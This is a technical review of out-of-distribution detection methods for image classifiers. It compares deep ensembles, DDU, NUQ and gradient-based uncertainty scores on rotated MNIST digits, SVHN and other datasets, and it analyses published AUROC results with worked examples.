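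Suppose that any new network would read a certain rotated digit as a 4 with probability 0.6 and as a 9 with probability 0.4, and would read a certain photograph as one of two digits with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With five confident members, the photograph gets the higher score by chance about 15% of the time, and the two tie about 32% of the time. As the ensemble grows, the scores settle at 0.67 for the digit and 0.50 for the photograph, so the digit always scores higher, which is the wrong order. If adding members improved the result on rotated digits, noise would be part of the problem, while no change or a worse result would support the explanation based on conflict over labels.

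Kotelevskii and colleagues found that larger ensembles helped little on natural images. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from SVHN barely changed with ensemble size. On ImageNet, going from two to nine networks raised the AUROC from 0.498 to 0.526 for new classes and from 0.847 to 0.861 for artistic renditions. They did not vary the number of networks on digits.

### Training every network in the same way

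Spectral normalisation should make a network's logits change more gradually as a digit turns, which could shift the angle at which the predicted label changes. It could also flatten the logits of the SVHN photographs and raise their entropy. Since the ensemble members may not have had it, a fair test would train five networks with spectral normalisation and five without, score each group as an ensemble, and fit DDU to every network. If the ensemble matched DDU when both used the same kind of network, the original gap would come from training, not the scoring method.

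The same ten networks would allow a more direct check of the role of softmax. The energy score is computed from the logits $z_k$ without normalising them:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

An image with a logit of 10 for the 7 and 4 for every other digit has the same softmax probabilities as one with −2 and −8. Their energies are −10.0 and 2.0, so the second image, which matches every digit poorly, gets a much higher uncertainty score. Averaging energy over an ensemble keeps this information, and in Xia and Bouganis's experiment it reached an AUROC of 0.902, the best of the scores they compared.

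Energy does not always help, though. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, Kotelevskii and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.620 for a single network's energy, the lowest of their ten methods. Comparing energy with entropy on rotated digits would still be informative, because the members and their errors stay the same and only the treatment of the logits changes. If averaged energy ranked the SVHN photographs above the rotated digits and averaged entropy did not, the softmax step would be the main cause of the confusion. No one appears to have published this test, or any of the other three, on rotated digits and SVHN.

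## How do feature-density methods score the same images, and when do they fail?

DDU and NUQ score an image by how few training images have similar features, so doubt about its label has little or no effect on the score. These methods can fail because a network trained to tell digits apart may not learn features that distinguish a photograph from its training images.

### DDU: one Gaussian per digit

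*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* starts with the ordinary training of a single classifier. The network has residual connections and spectral normalisation, whose purpose is to keep different images apart in the features. After training, a program runs every training image through the network once and records its features $z$. For each digit $c$, with $n_c$ of the $N$ training images, it computes a mean, a covariance matrix and a share:

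$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

For the digit 4, for example, the mean is the centre of the cluster of 4s. The covariance matrix describes how far the cluster extends in each direction and which features vary together. The older Mahalanobis detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes, but *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* found that using a separate one for each class improved detection.

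The density of a new image's features is the weighted sum of the ten Gaussians:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c), \qquad \log \mathcal N = -\tfrac12 d_c(z)^2 - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c - \tfrac D2\log 2\pi.$$

Here $D$ is the number of features and $d_c(z)$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of class $c$, which measures each direction in units of the cluster's own spread:

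$$d_c(z)^2 = (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The determinant lowers the peak of a cluster spread over a large region. The uncertainty score is $-\log q(z)$, so rare features receive high uncertainty.

DDU uses the entropy of the softmax to judge whether an image is ambiguous, but disregards the softmax if the image's feature density is low. The ten Gaussians could also classify images without the softmax. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy was 95.9%, against 96.0% for the softmax, but their calibration error was nearly twice as large.

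The original method takes its features from the last convolutional layer. For the digit test, Kotelevskii and colleagues used the ten logits instead, so $D$ was 10.

### Three images at different distances

Suppose one class has its centre at the origin and the identity matrix as its covariance. The log-density at distance $d$ is then $-d^2/2$ plus a constant. Without the constant, a rotated digit at distance 3 gets −4.5 and an SVHN photograph at distance 10 gets −50. The photograph's density is lower by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁹, so DDU ranks it as more uncertain, as this test requires.

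At distance 20 the photograph would get −200, since this score, unlike entropy, has no ceiling.

Whether distance 3 is unusual depends on the number of features. With two features, only about 1% of the training images lie farther out. With ten, the average squared distance of the training images is 10, so a rotated digit at distance 3 would be indistinguishable by distance from an ordinary upright one. The farthest 1% of training images would then lie beyond about 4.8.

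With a second class of equal weight, a rotated 4 at distance 3 from the 4s and far from the 9s has a log-density of $\log(0.5\,e^{-4.5}) = -5.2$. If it is also at distance 3 from the 9s, the two classes' densities add and its log-density rises to −4.5. A softmax that splits evenly between the two labels has an entropy of 0.69, so being close to both classes makes the digit more uncertain by entropy but slightly less uncertain by density. This difference may well explain the gap between DDU and the ensemble.

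This holds only if the clusters are close together. If the centres of the 4s and the 9s are 20 units apart, a digit halfway between them is at distance 10 from both and scores −50, the same as the photograph. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* makes a similar objection to DUQ, an earlier method based on the distance to the nearest class centre, because an ambiguous image between two centres looks far from both. The near-ideal curve for DDU suggests that few rotated digits were as far out as the photographs.

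### NUQ: weighting nearby training images

NUQ replaces the Gaussians with a kernel $K_\lambda$, a function that gives each training image a weight according to its distance from the new one. The weight is largest at distance zero and falls off quickly, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\lambda$. The estimated probability of digit $c$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to training images with that label:

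$$\hat p(c\mid z) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb 1[y_i=c]\,K_\lambda(z-z_i)}{\sum_i K_\lambda(z-z_i)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[y_i=c]$ is 1 if training image $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise.

To get from here to an uncertainty score, Kotelevskii and colleagues use a known bound for two classes. The excess error of a classifier, meaning its error above that of the best possible one, is at most twice the gap between the estimated and the true label probability. With many training images, this gap approximately follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

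$$\tau^2(z) = \frac{C}{N}\,\frac{\sigma^2(z)}{p(z)}.$$

$N$ is the number of training images and $C$ is a constant that depends on the kernel. The density of the training features at $z$ is $p(z)$, and $\sigma^2(z)$ is the variance of the label there, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, taken for the class where it is largest. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the epistemic score is

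$$U_e(z) = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\tau(z).$$

Suppose a rotated 4 has five training neighbours. Three are 4s with weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two are 9s with weights 0.3 and 0.2. The 4s have 1.5 of the total weight of 2.0, so $\hat p(4)$ is 0.75 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1875. Now suppose a photograph has the same five neighbours but is so far from them that every weight is a thousand times smaller. The label probabilities are the same because the common factor cancels, just as a constant added to all the logits cancels in the softmax. But the density is a thousand times lower, and $U_e$ is about 32 times higher.

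Far from the training data, $U_e$ can exceed 1, which is impossible for an error rate. This happens because the normal approximation assumes many training images nearby, and there are none. $U_e$ can still be useful for ranking images, since it keeps growing as the density falls.

If every neighbour of a photograph is an 8, then $\hat p(8)$ is 1, the label variance $\sigma^2$ is 0, and the epistemic score is 0 however low the density. The published algorithm has no term to prevent this. It can't have happened often in the digit test, or many photographs would have ranked among the most certain images. So either the code handles the case or the neighbours usually had mixed labels.

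When $\sigma^2$ does not collapse in this way, the ranking of the images depends almost entirely on the density $p(z)$, because $\sigma^2$ can never exceed 0.25 while $p(z)$ can vary by dozens of orders of magnitude. NUQ therefore gives nearly the same ranking as DDU when both use one Gaussian per class for the density.

NUQ sums over only the nearest neighbours, which it finds with a graph-based search, because summing over the whole training set would be slow and distant images have almost no weight. On a sample of 75,000 ImageNet photographs, 20 neighbours gave results close to the best. Scoring the ImageNet test set added 21 seconds to the network's own 225, or about 9%, whereas an ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation.

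### A Gaussian or a kernel?

One Gaussian per class assumes that each digit's features form a single oval cloud. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and some without, and a network might put the two forms in separate clusters. Take a single feature and two equal clusters of 7s, at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 10:

| Position | True density | One fitted Gaussian |
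|---|---|---|
| Centre of a cluster (3) | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Empty gap between them (0) | 0.004 | 0.126 |

An image in the gap between the two clusters would score as more familiar than a typical 7. A kernel density estimate with a narrow bandwidth would follow the clusters and give the gap a low density.

A kernel relies on training images close to the point being scored, and these become scarce as the number of features grows. On the features of the second-last layer for CIFAR-100, Kotelevskii and colleagues found an AUROC against SVHN of 0.897 with Gaussians and 0.844 or 0.848 with kernels. The kernel did better on ImageNet, where NUQ with a kernel reached 0.824 at detecting the unknown classes of ImageNet-O, compared with 0.741 for DDU. The team suspects that ImageNet's features form less regular clusters. A two-dimensional projection of 15 classes fits that idea, though such projections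 distort shapes.

A Gaussian fitted to $D$ features has an invertible covariance matrix only if the class has more than $D$ training images. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* trained a ResNet-18 on 1% of a digit dataset, about 1,200 images or 120 per class, and the average log-density of the test images was −2.7 × 10¹⁴. With 10% of the data, it was −1,279. The paper interprets the rise as epistemic uncertainty falling with more data. Some of the rise probably comes from covariance matrices that were nearly impossible to invert, since a ResNet-18 normally has 512 features in its last layer. The digit test avoids this problem because it has about 6,000 training images per class and only ten logits.

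### Feature collapse

If the SVHN photograph in the earlier example were at distance 1 from the single class at the origin instead of 10, its log-density would be −0.5, higher than the rotated digit's −4.5. DDU would then rank the photograph as more familiar than the digit. This is feature collapse, in which the network maps an image unlike the training data into a region full of training features. A better density estimate cannot fix this, because the features no longer contain the information that would separate the photograph from a digit.

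Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because a feature that separates photographs from digits does not help tell a 4 from a 9.

The remedy in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* is to encourage the features to respect distances between images. For any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, the feature extractor $f$ should satisfy

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert,$$

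with $K_L$ above zero. The lower bound keeps different images from landing on the same features. The upper bound keeps small changes to an image from moving its features a long way.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + g(x)$, where $g$ stands for its convolutions. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch a difference. Suppose that it keeps the change in $g$ to at most $c$ times the change in its input. The triangle inequality then gives

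$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x_1+g(x_1))-(x_2+g(x_2))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

With $c$ at 0.5, two images that are 10 apart before the block are between 5 and 15 apart after it. Without the residual connection, the block would compute only $g(x)$, and the distance could be anything from 0 to 5. Spectral normalisation alone therefore provides only the upper bound.

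The guarantee is weaker in practice. After four such blocks, the two images could be as little as 0.6 apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* set the spectral normalisation limit at 3 in its digit experiments, which allows $c$ to exceed 1, and in that case there is no lower bound. Any continuous function from 784 pixel values to 512 features, or to ten logits, must also give some different images the same output.

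Two smaller changes to the network help retain information. A standard ResNet shrinks the image on some residual connections by keeping one pixel from each block of four, while DDU averages all four. DDU also uses an activation function that passes on 1% of a negative value instead of setting it to zero.

### The evidence on Dirty-MNIST

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tested the idea on Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary MNIST and half digits with more than one plausible label. A generative network makes each ambiguous digit by compressing two MNIST digits into short codes, blending the codes and turning the result back into an image. The image then gets several labels based on probabilities from an ensemble of classifiers. The dataset has 120,000 training and 20,000 test images. The out-of-distribution images were pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST.

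| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, because many ambiguous digits have as much entropy as the clothes. How well feature density did depended heavily on the network. The densities of digits and clothes overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections. They did not overlap in ResNet-18, so its features did not collapse for these images. In LeNet, density did worse than entropy.

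An overlap in density does not prove that features have collapsed, according to a footnote in the paper. In the example with one class at the origin, a digit at (3, 0) and a coat at (−3, 0) have equal density although their features are 6 units apart. LeNet's poor result could come partly from clusters that a single Gaussian fits badly.

The three networks also differ in depth, so the table cannot show which ingredient mattered. Experiments with natural images go further. These are AUROCs against SVHN, averaged over 25 runs:

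| Training set | Network | Density, no spectral normalisation | Density, with spectral normalisation | Entropy, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.796 |

Spectral normalisation made little difference except for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. The type of network made a large difference, which the paper attributes to residual connections. That is plausible, but a Wide-ResNet also classifies more accurately than VGG-16, and no two networks in the comparison differ only in their residual connections. In VGG-16, the ensemble beat feature density on both datasets, so whether DDU ranks above ensembles depends on the network.

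### Why was a small network enough for rotated digits and SVHN?

The digit network of Kotelevskii and colleagues resembles LeNet more than a ResNet, and their description mentions no residual connections. Without these, even spectral normalisation sets no lower bound on the distance between the features of different inputs. By the reasoning behind DDU, the network's features could have collapsed, yet both methods separated rotated digits from SVHN almost perfectly.

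The most important reason may be that feature collapse can help in this test. If the network maps a rotated 7 onto the features of upright 7s, the rotated 7 gets a high density, which is the correct result here. Collapse does harm only when the network maps SVHN photographs onto the features of MNIST digits.

SVHN photographs are also harder to confuse with MNIST digits than Fashion-MNIST clothes are, because Fashion-MNIST shares MNIST's black background, while SVHN differs in almost every pixel. With black as 0 and white as 1, a uniform mid-grey image differs by 0.5 from each of the 784 pixels of a black-and-white digit, which gives a Euclidean distance of 14. If rotating a digit with 100 white pixels moves half of them onto previously black pixels, the rotated digit is at distance 10 from the original, and it may be even closer to a slanted training digit. A grey background changes the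 input of every filter at every position. Batch normalisation does not remove this change, because at test time it uses averages from the training digits.

Kotelevskii and colleagues also used easier training data. They trained on ordinary MNIST, whose clusters should be tighter and further apart than those of Dirty-MNIST. Half of Dirty-MNIST consists of ambiguous digits, whose features probably lie between the classes. These digits widen the ten Gaussians and fill the gaps where out-of-distribution images would otherwise stand out.

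No published experiment separates these explanations. A first test could run Fashion-MNIST through the same small network, which would take little compute. If density still worked well, the ambiguous training digits probably caused LeNet's failure. Otherwise, the result on SVHN would be due more to the photographs than to the method.

### Distant features and foreign images

An image with unusual features isn't necessarily out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues argue that feature-density methods can also miss out-of-distribution images because their features may look ordinary. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

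Distance-preserving features would probably not solve this. They keep images apart if their pixels are far apart, but a photograph of a dog can be as close in pixels to a photograph of a cat as two cat photographs are to each other. This case is more like a rotated 7 that looks like an upright 1 than like SVHN, whose pixels are far from the training data.

Their second objection is that some features vary a great deal but are unrelated to the shift. On four ImageNet networks, they compared the Mahalanobis distance on all features with the distance on only the most useful combinations of features, which they chose using the foreign images. Using only these combinations raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In a vision transformer, however, the 32 combinations that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing the right ones requires knowing the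 foreign dataset in advance.

The digit test uses only ten logits, which leaves less room for irrelevant features, and the good result shows that they contained enough information to separate the SVHN photographs from the MNIST digits. The objection still limits what we can conclude from this result, because a network whose features happen to respond to a grey background may have none that respond to another kind of foreign image. A test with SVHN alone would not reveal that gap.

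### Layers and training loss

The layer the features come from can change the result, but the difference can be small. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, DDU's AUROC was only 0.014 higher with features from the second-to-last layer than with the logits, which is within the variation Kotelevskii and colleagues found between training runs.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) describes GOEN, a method that combines features from two layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. An early layer supplies 128 features that mostly describe texture and colour, and the last stage supplies 512 that relate more to the classes. GOEN scales the features to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. A small second network then combines this distance with two other scores. It is trained on ordinary images, random noise and 5,000 SVHN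 photographs that are not used in the test.

Ray also tried CenterLoss, an addition to the training loss that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The average in the table covers SVHN, 50 unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100, and noise:

| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.607 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble of five, scored by disagreement | 0.877 | 0.883 |
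| GOEN with CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| GOEN with CenterLoss, last stage only | 0.899 | 0.927 |
| GOEN with CenterLoss, no SVHN in training | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| GOEN without CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.948 |

In the first two rows, the plain feature distance did far worse than the ensemble, the reverse of their order in the digit test. DDU reached 0.979 on the same pair of datasets, so features that separate them well do exist. The network used for Ray's plain distance classified only 87% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 96% for the Wide-ResNet in the DDU experiments, so poor training may account for much of the gap.

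The main finding, that CenterLoss harms detection, rests on a single random seed, with an average score of 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss averaged 0.934 with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the single-seed difference of 0.0117 is only about 1.4 standard deviations. The version without CenterLoss scored higher than the best of those five runs (0.945), but it was run only once. The benefit of the second layer, 0.0096, is about as large and equally uncertain.

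GOEN's training included SVHN images, which could have given it an unfair advantage on SVHN. With a single seed, it still beat the ensemble there when those images were left out. Ray writes that leaving them out lowered the AUROC on SVHN, but the results table shows a slight rise, from 0.916 to 0.922. The sentence appears to give the CIFAR-100 figure by mistake.

Ray suggests that CenterLoss squeezes the space between classes and makes the covariance matrix unreliable. Tight clusters alone would not change the ranking. If the cluster at the origin shrinks to half its width and the rotated digit and the photograph don't move, their distances from the origin, in units of the cluster's spread, double from 3 and 10 to 6 and 20. The log-densities fall to −18 and −200, up to the same constant, so the photograph still gets the higher uncertainty. CenterLoss could reverse the order only if it also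 moved the foreign images or changed the shape of the clusters so that some directions count far more than others.

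## Is a rotated digit harder to tell from an upright one than an image from another dataset?

Two experiments on MNIST had opposite results. In one, an ensemble detected rotated digits far less reliably than clothing or Japanese characters. In the other, an ensemble detected digits turned by 90 degrees more reliably than clothing. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of angles and the number of networks. Upright digits are the in-distribution data in both experiments, so a high AUROC means the ensemble is usually more uncertain about rotated digits than upright ones.

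### Two ensembles, two rankings

In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) used a very small network with 15,910 weights and one hidden layer of 20 units. It classifies 95.2% of the test digits correctly, which is low for MNIST. They rotated the test digits by 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15 and averaged the AUROC over the 12 angles. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) used a network with four hidden layers of 100 units and reported a result only for 90 degrees.

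| Images to tell from upright digits | Miani and colleagues, 3 networks | Miani and colleagues, 10 networks | Postels and colleagues, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.896 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.96 | 1.00 | – |
| Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | – | – | 0.979 |
| Digits rotated by 15° to 180°, average | 0.71 | 0.79 | – |
| Digits rotated by 90° | – | – | 0.965 |
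| White noise | – | – | 0.785 |

When both sides use ten networks, the results for clothing are nearly the same. Miani and colleagues tested only one ten-network ensemble, so their ten-network results have no measure of spread. Their three-network result for clothing varied by 0.04 between ensembles, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.90 may be chance. The gain on rotated digits, from 0.71 to 0.79, is large compared with a spread of 0.02.

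Simple arithmetic shows how much of the remaining gap averaging could explain. Twelve AUROCs with a mean of 0.79 add up to 9.48. Suppose that the ensemble reached 0.965, the figure for a quarter turn, at all five angles from 60 to 120 degrees. The other seven angles would then average

$$\frac{9.48 - 5 \times 0.965}{7} = 0.665,$$

which is believable for a group that includes 15 and 30 degrees. For the three-network ensemble, the same calculation leaves 0.53, barely better than guessing. That is hard to believe when the group also includes 45 and 135 degrees. So averaging can reconcile the two ten-network results, but the three-network ensemble was probably worse at large angles too. Miani and colleagues plot the AUROC at each angle without printing the values.

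A 180-degree rotation also lowers the average, because the 0s, 1s and 8s that make up 31% of the test digits look much the same upside down. If they scored like ordinary digits, the AUROC could not exceed 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.85, even if the ensemble detected all the others perfectly. If upside-down 6s and 9s also scored like upright 9s and 6s, the limit would drop to about 0.75.

Only the 0 nearly keeps its shape when rotated 90 degrees, so the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.951. The ensemble of Postels and colleagues exceeded this limit, so rotated 0s must also look somewhat unusual. Most people write a 0 taller than it is wide, and a quarter turn makes it wider than it is tall.

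A quarter turn is not always easy to detect. When Postels and colleagues trained an ensemble on Fashion-MNIST, it detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.962 but clothes turned by 90 degrees with 0.670. The ten-network ensemble of Miani and colleagues, also trained on Fashion-MNIST, averaged 0.90 over its rotations. Small angles cannot explain this second disagreement, because the average includes them and is still higher than 0.670.

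The two ensembles of clothing classifiers also differ in architecture and in how they measure uncertainty. Miani and colleagues used LeNet, a convolutional network, and measured uncertainty as the variance of the networks' outputs. Postels and colleagues used fully connected networks and measured it by mutual information. Neither experiment varies these choices separately, so the close agreement on MNIST may be partly luck.

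White noise looks less like a digit than anything else in the table, but the ensemble of Postels and colleagues detected it worst, so none of these AUROCs should be treated as a distance. The ten networks probably agreed on much of the noise, either confidently or because they were equally unsure, and disagreed more about a digit on its side. This fits the explanation based on doubt about the label, although Kotelevskii and colleagues used total entropy, which would also be high when all the networks are unsure.

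### Detection by layer

Postels and colleagues also fitted a density to the features at several depths of a single network, using five Gaussians per class. The last layer of the ResNet-18 is the ten logits. The last column gives their ten-network ensemble for comparison.

| Training images | Images to detect | First layer | Second layer tested | Third layer tested | Last layer tested | Ensemble |
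|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Digits at 90° | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 0.975 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | House numbers at 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Photographs at 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
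| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

Depth has opposite effects on rotated images in the two kinds of network. In the fully connected network, every first-layer unit computes a weighted sum over the whole image, so it responds to where the strokes are, and a quarter turn moves almost all of them. In the ResNet, a first-layer unit covers only a small patch. A patch of a rotated house number contains an edge, a corner or a piece of wall, which upright house numbers also contain in many directions. Only later layers combine patches into shapes that have a right way up. Postels and colleagues give much the same reason for the weak result in early convolutional layers.

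Rotation artefacts can't explain these results. A quarter turn moves each pixel exactly onto another, so it needs no interpolation and leaves no black corners.

In the digit network, AUROC falls by 0.164 for clothing from the first layer to the last one tested, but by only 0.043 for rotated digits. This is probably because stroke direction helps to tell digits apart, so the network retains it. Large bright areas, which distinguish clothes from digits, are less useful for that task.

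The finding that early layers respond more quickly to rotation comes from a separate plot of AUROC against angle. Postels and colleagues plot it in steps of 20 degrees, which skip 90, and don't print the values. In that plot, late-layer density behaved much like the ensemble and dropout scores.

#### What the figures imply for rotated against foreign images

Kotelevskii and colleagues asked for a different ranking, in which foreign images score above rotated ones. The earlier model of normally distributed scores with equal spread gives a rough estimate of it. If a method detects foreign images with an AUROC of $A_f$ and rotated ones with $A_r$, each against the ordinary test images, then

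$$\text{AUROC (foreign above rotated)} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A_f) - \Phi^{-1}(A_r)\big).$$

| Network and foreign images | First layer | Last layer tested | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, Fashion-MNIST against digits at 90° | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| House-number network, CIFAR-10 against house numbers at 90° | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Real scores don't have equal spread, so the second decimal of these estimates means little. The estimates still suggest that density in the late layers of the digit network would do no better than the ensemble, and that both would usually rank a shirt as more familiar than a 7 on its side. In the house-number network, the logits would barely separate the two groups, while the first layer would separate them almost perfectly.

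This makes the result for DDU and NUQ look less general. Both used logits and ranked nearly all house-number photographs as more uncertain than digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees. That advantage might disappear at 90 degrees, or with clothing images in place of house numbers. Their network also had spectral normalisation, which the networks of Postels and colleagues lacked, so the estimates do not carry over directly.

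#### Training can change what a layer keeps

Postels and colleagues tried to make the last hidden layer of the digit network keep more information. They added a second network that reconstructs the input image from that layer, and included the reconstruction error in the training loss. The more weight they gave this error, the better the layer's density detected both clothing and rotated digits, with little change in accuracy. So detection gets worse with depth partly because of the training objective.

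Their results for mirrored house numbers may show the opposite effect. Swapping left and right gave an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, in all four layers of the ResNet and in the ensemble, although a mirrored 2 or 7 is not a digit. In the digit network, the ensemble detected mirrored digits with an AUROC of 0.905. Random mirroring is a routine step when training on photographs and would explain the chance result, but their description of the training does not mention it.

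### How an AUROC can fall below 0.5

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, a house number scored as more familiar than an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph in about 96% of pairs.

Postels and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of models that estimate the density of images, but do not work out the cause. One plausible cause is contrast. In a Gaussian with 512 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, a typical training image lies about 22.6 (√512) from the centre and has a log-density of −256 plus a constant. A smooth, pale image whose features are all half as large has a log-density of −64 plus the same constant. The density is highest at the centre, even though almost no training image lies there. Many SVHN photographs are blurry and plain, which would put them near the centre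 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The same mechanism would make CIFAR-10 easy to detect for a network trained on SVHN, where the first layer reached 0.991.

#### Scores based on gradients

Miani and colleagues found several scores below 0.5 on digits, with a method that uses neither an ensemble nor a density. They ask how much the outputs for an image would change if the trained weights shifted slightly. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the ten outputs with respect to all the weights. If the weights vary randomly with covariance $M$, the total variance of the outputs is approximately

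$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(J(x)\,M\,J(x)^{\top}\big).$$

The training images determine $M$. Some directions in weight space strongly affect the outputs for the training images, so the data fix the weights in those directions. Let the columns of $U$ be the $k$ strongest of these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Setting $M = I - UU^{\top}$ allows the weights to vary only in the remaining directions, and the score becomes

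$$\lVert J(x)\rVert^2 - \lVert J(x)\,U\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. An image gets a high score if its outputs depend on weights that the training images left free.

Storing $U$ takes as much memory as $k$ copies of the network. In the main comparison, Miani and colleagues allowed three copies, so most methods could use only three directions. Their own method compresses the directions, which made room for 45. These are the results for the small digit network:

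| Score | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | Rotated digits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Sketched Lanczos, 45 directions | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| SCOD, 3 directions | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Local ensembles, 3 directions | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SWAG | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

SWAG estimates $M$ from the weights that the network passes through during training. Despite the name, local ensembles use a single network. For the last four scores in the table, rotated digits were easier to detect than clothing or Japanese characters, but only because the clothing and characters scored as more familiar than MNIST itself.

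Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.26 to 0.74, but it would ruin detection in a case where the original score works well. Sketched Lanczos detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.94 on a LeNet trained on clothing, and reversing the score would lower that to 0.06.

Miani and colleagues do not explain the low values. The shape of the network suggests a cause. Each hidden unit $j$ adds up the pixels $x_i$ with weights $v_{ji}$ and passes the sum through the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. If $h_j$ is the result and $w_{kj}$ the weight that connects it to output $k$, then

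$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial v_{ji}} = w_{kj}\,(1 - h_j^2)\,x_i.$$

Suppose the sum is 0.5 for a digit and 3 for a shirt, which has many more bright pixels. The factor $1 - h_j^2$ is then 0.79 for the digit and 0.01 for the shirt. Because the score uses squared derivatives, the shirt's contribution through this unit shrinks by a factor of about 6,000, and its extra bright pixels offset very little of this. The factor affects the derivatives for the weights into the hidden layer, which make up 98.6% of the network's weights. Even a strange-looking image can therefore get a low score if it is bright enough to saturate the hidden units.

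This account fits the other results fairly well. Digits are darker than clothes, so a network trained on clothes should give digits a high score, and it did. Rotation hardly changes a digit's brightness, and the four scores on rotated digits ranged from 0.41 to 0.59, not far from chance. Using more directions helped little. With 150 directions, Sketched Lanczos reached 0.61 on rotated digits and 0.28 on clothing.

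Diagonal Laplace uses the same derivatives but gives each weight its own variance, which is large if that weight had little effect on the training images. Pixels in the black margin of MNIST are zero in nearly every training image, so the weights attached to them had almost no effect. Clothes and Japanese characters fill much of this margin, so the large variances of those weights make the predictions more uncertain, whereas a rotated digit mostly stays out of the margin. That would explain why diagonal Laplace did so well on images from other datasets and only moderately on rotated digits. If so, it should also flag an upright digit moved into a corner, which would be easy to check.

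#### Gradients from the last layers

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, which measures how much the predicted probabilities are expected to change when the weights vary. Across six tasks, SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks. One of the tasks is called Rotated MNIST, but the network there solves a regression problem, so its results don't apply to a classifier trained on upright digits.

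Sharma and colleagues often got better detection by using only the weights of the last few layers. On a large CIFAR-10 network, SCOD with all the layers did worse than plain softmax entropy, though its AUROC was still above 0.9. The researchers suspect that early layers compute generic features that suit most natural images. In the density results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, too, detection was useful only at the end of the network.

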